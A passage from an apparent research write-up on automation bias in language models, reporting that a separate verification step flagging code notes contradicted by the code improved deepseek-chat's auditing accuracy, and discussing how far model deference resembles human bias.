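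A separate verification step worked better. One call to the model compared every note with the code, and the auditing call then received a list of the notes that the code contradicted. In a preplanned test on new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54 to 66 percent when the notes gave false assurances, without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. The gain for qwen-plus was 6 points, which was not significant. In an earlier comparison, removing the refuted notes had helped less than showing them as refuted.

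The list included an instruction not to rely on the refuted notes, so the auditing call may have succeeded by deferring to the verifier instead of the tool. Its success does not prove that it examined the code more carefully. Like a display that marks mismatches, the procedure could reduce errors without making the user any more attentive.

### How far the comparison with people goes

These experiments show that deference can occur even when the evidence has been read, but not how often people defer for the same reason. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) points out that similar behaviour does not imply a shared mechanism, although different behaviour does imply different mechanisms. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) gives an example in which models made choices based on past outcomes. Their overall choices looked human but resulted from a strong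 tendency to follow the most recent events, which people did not share.

Models may also have learned some human errors from descriptions of them. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) proposes that published studies of biases can lead models to reproduce those biases, even when the studies clearly label them as errors. If this applies to automation bias, experiments like Skitka's may have contributed to the errors models now make.
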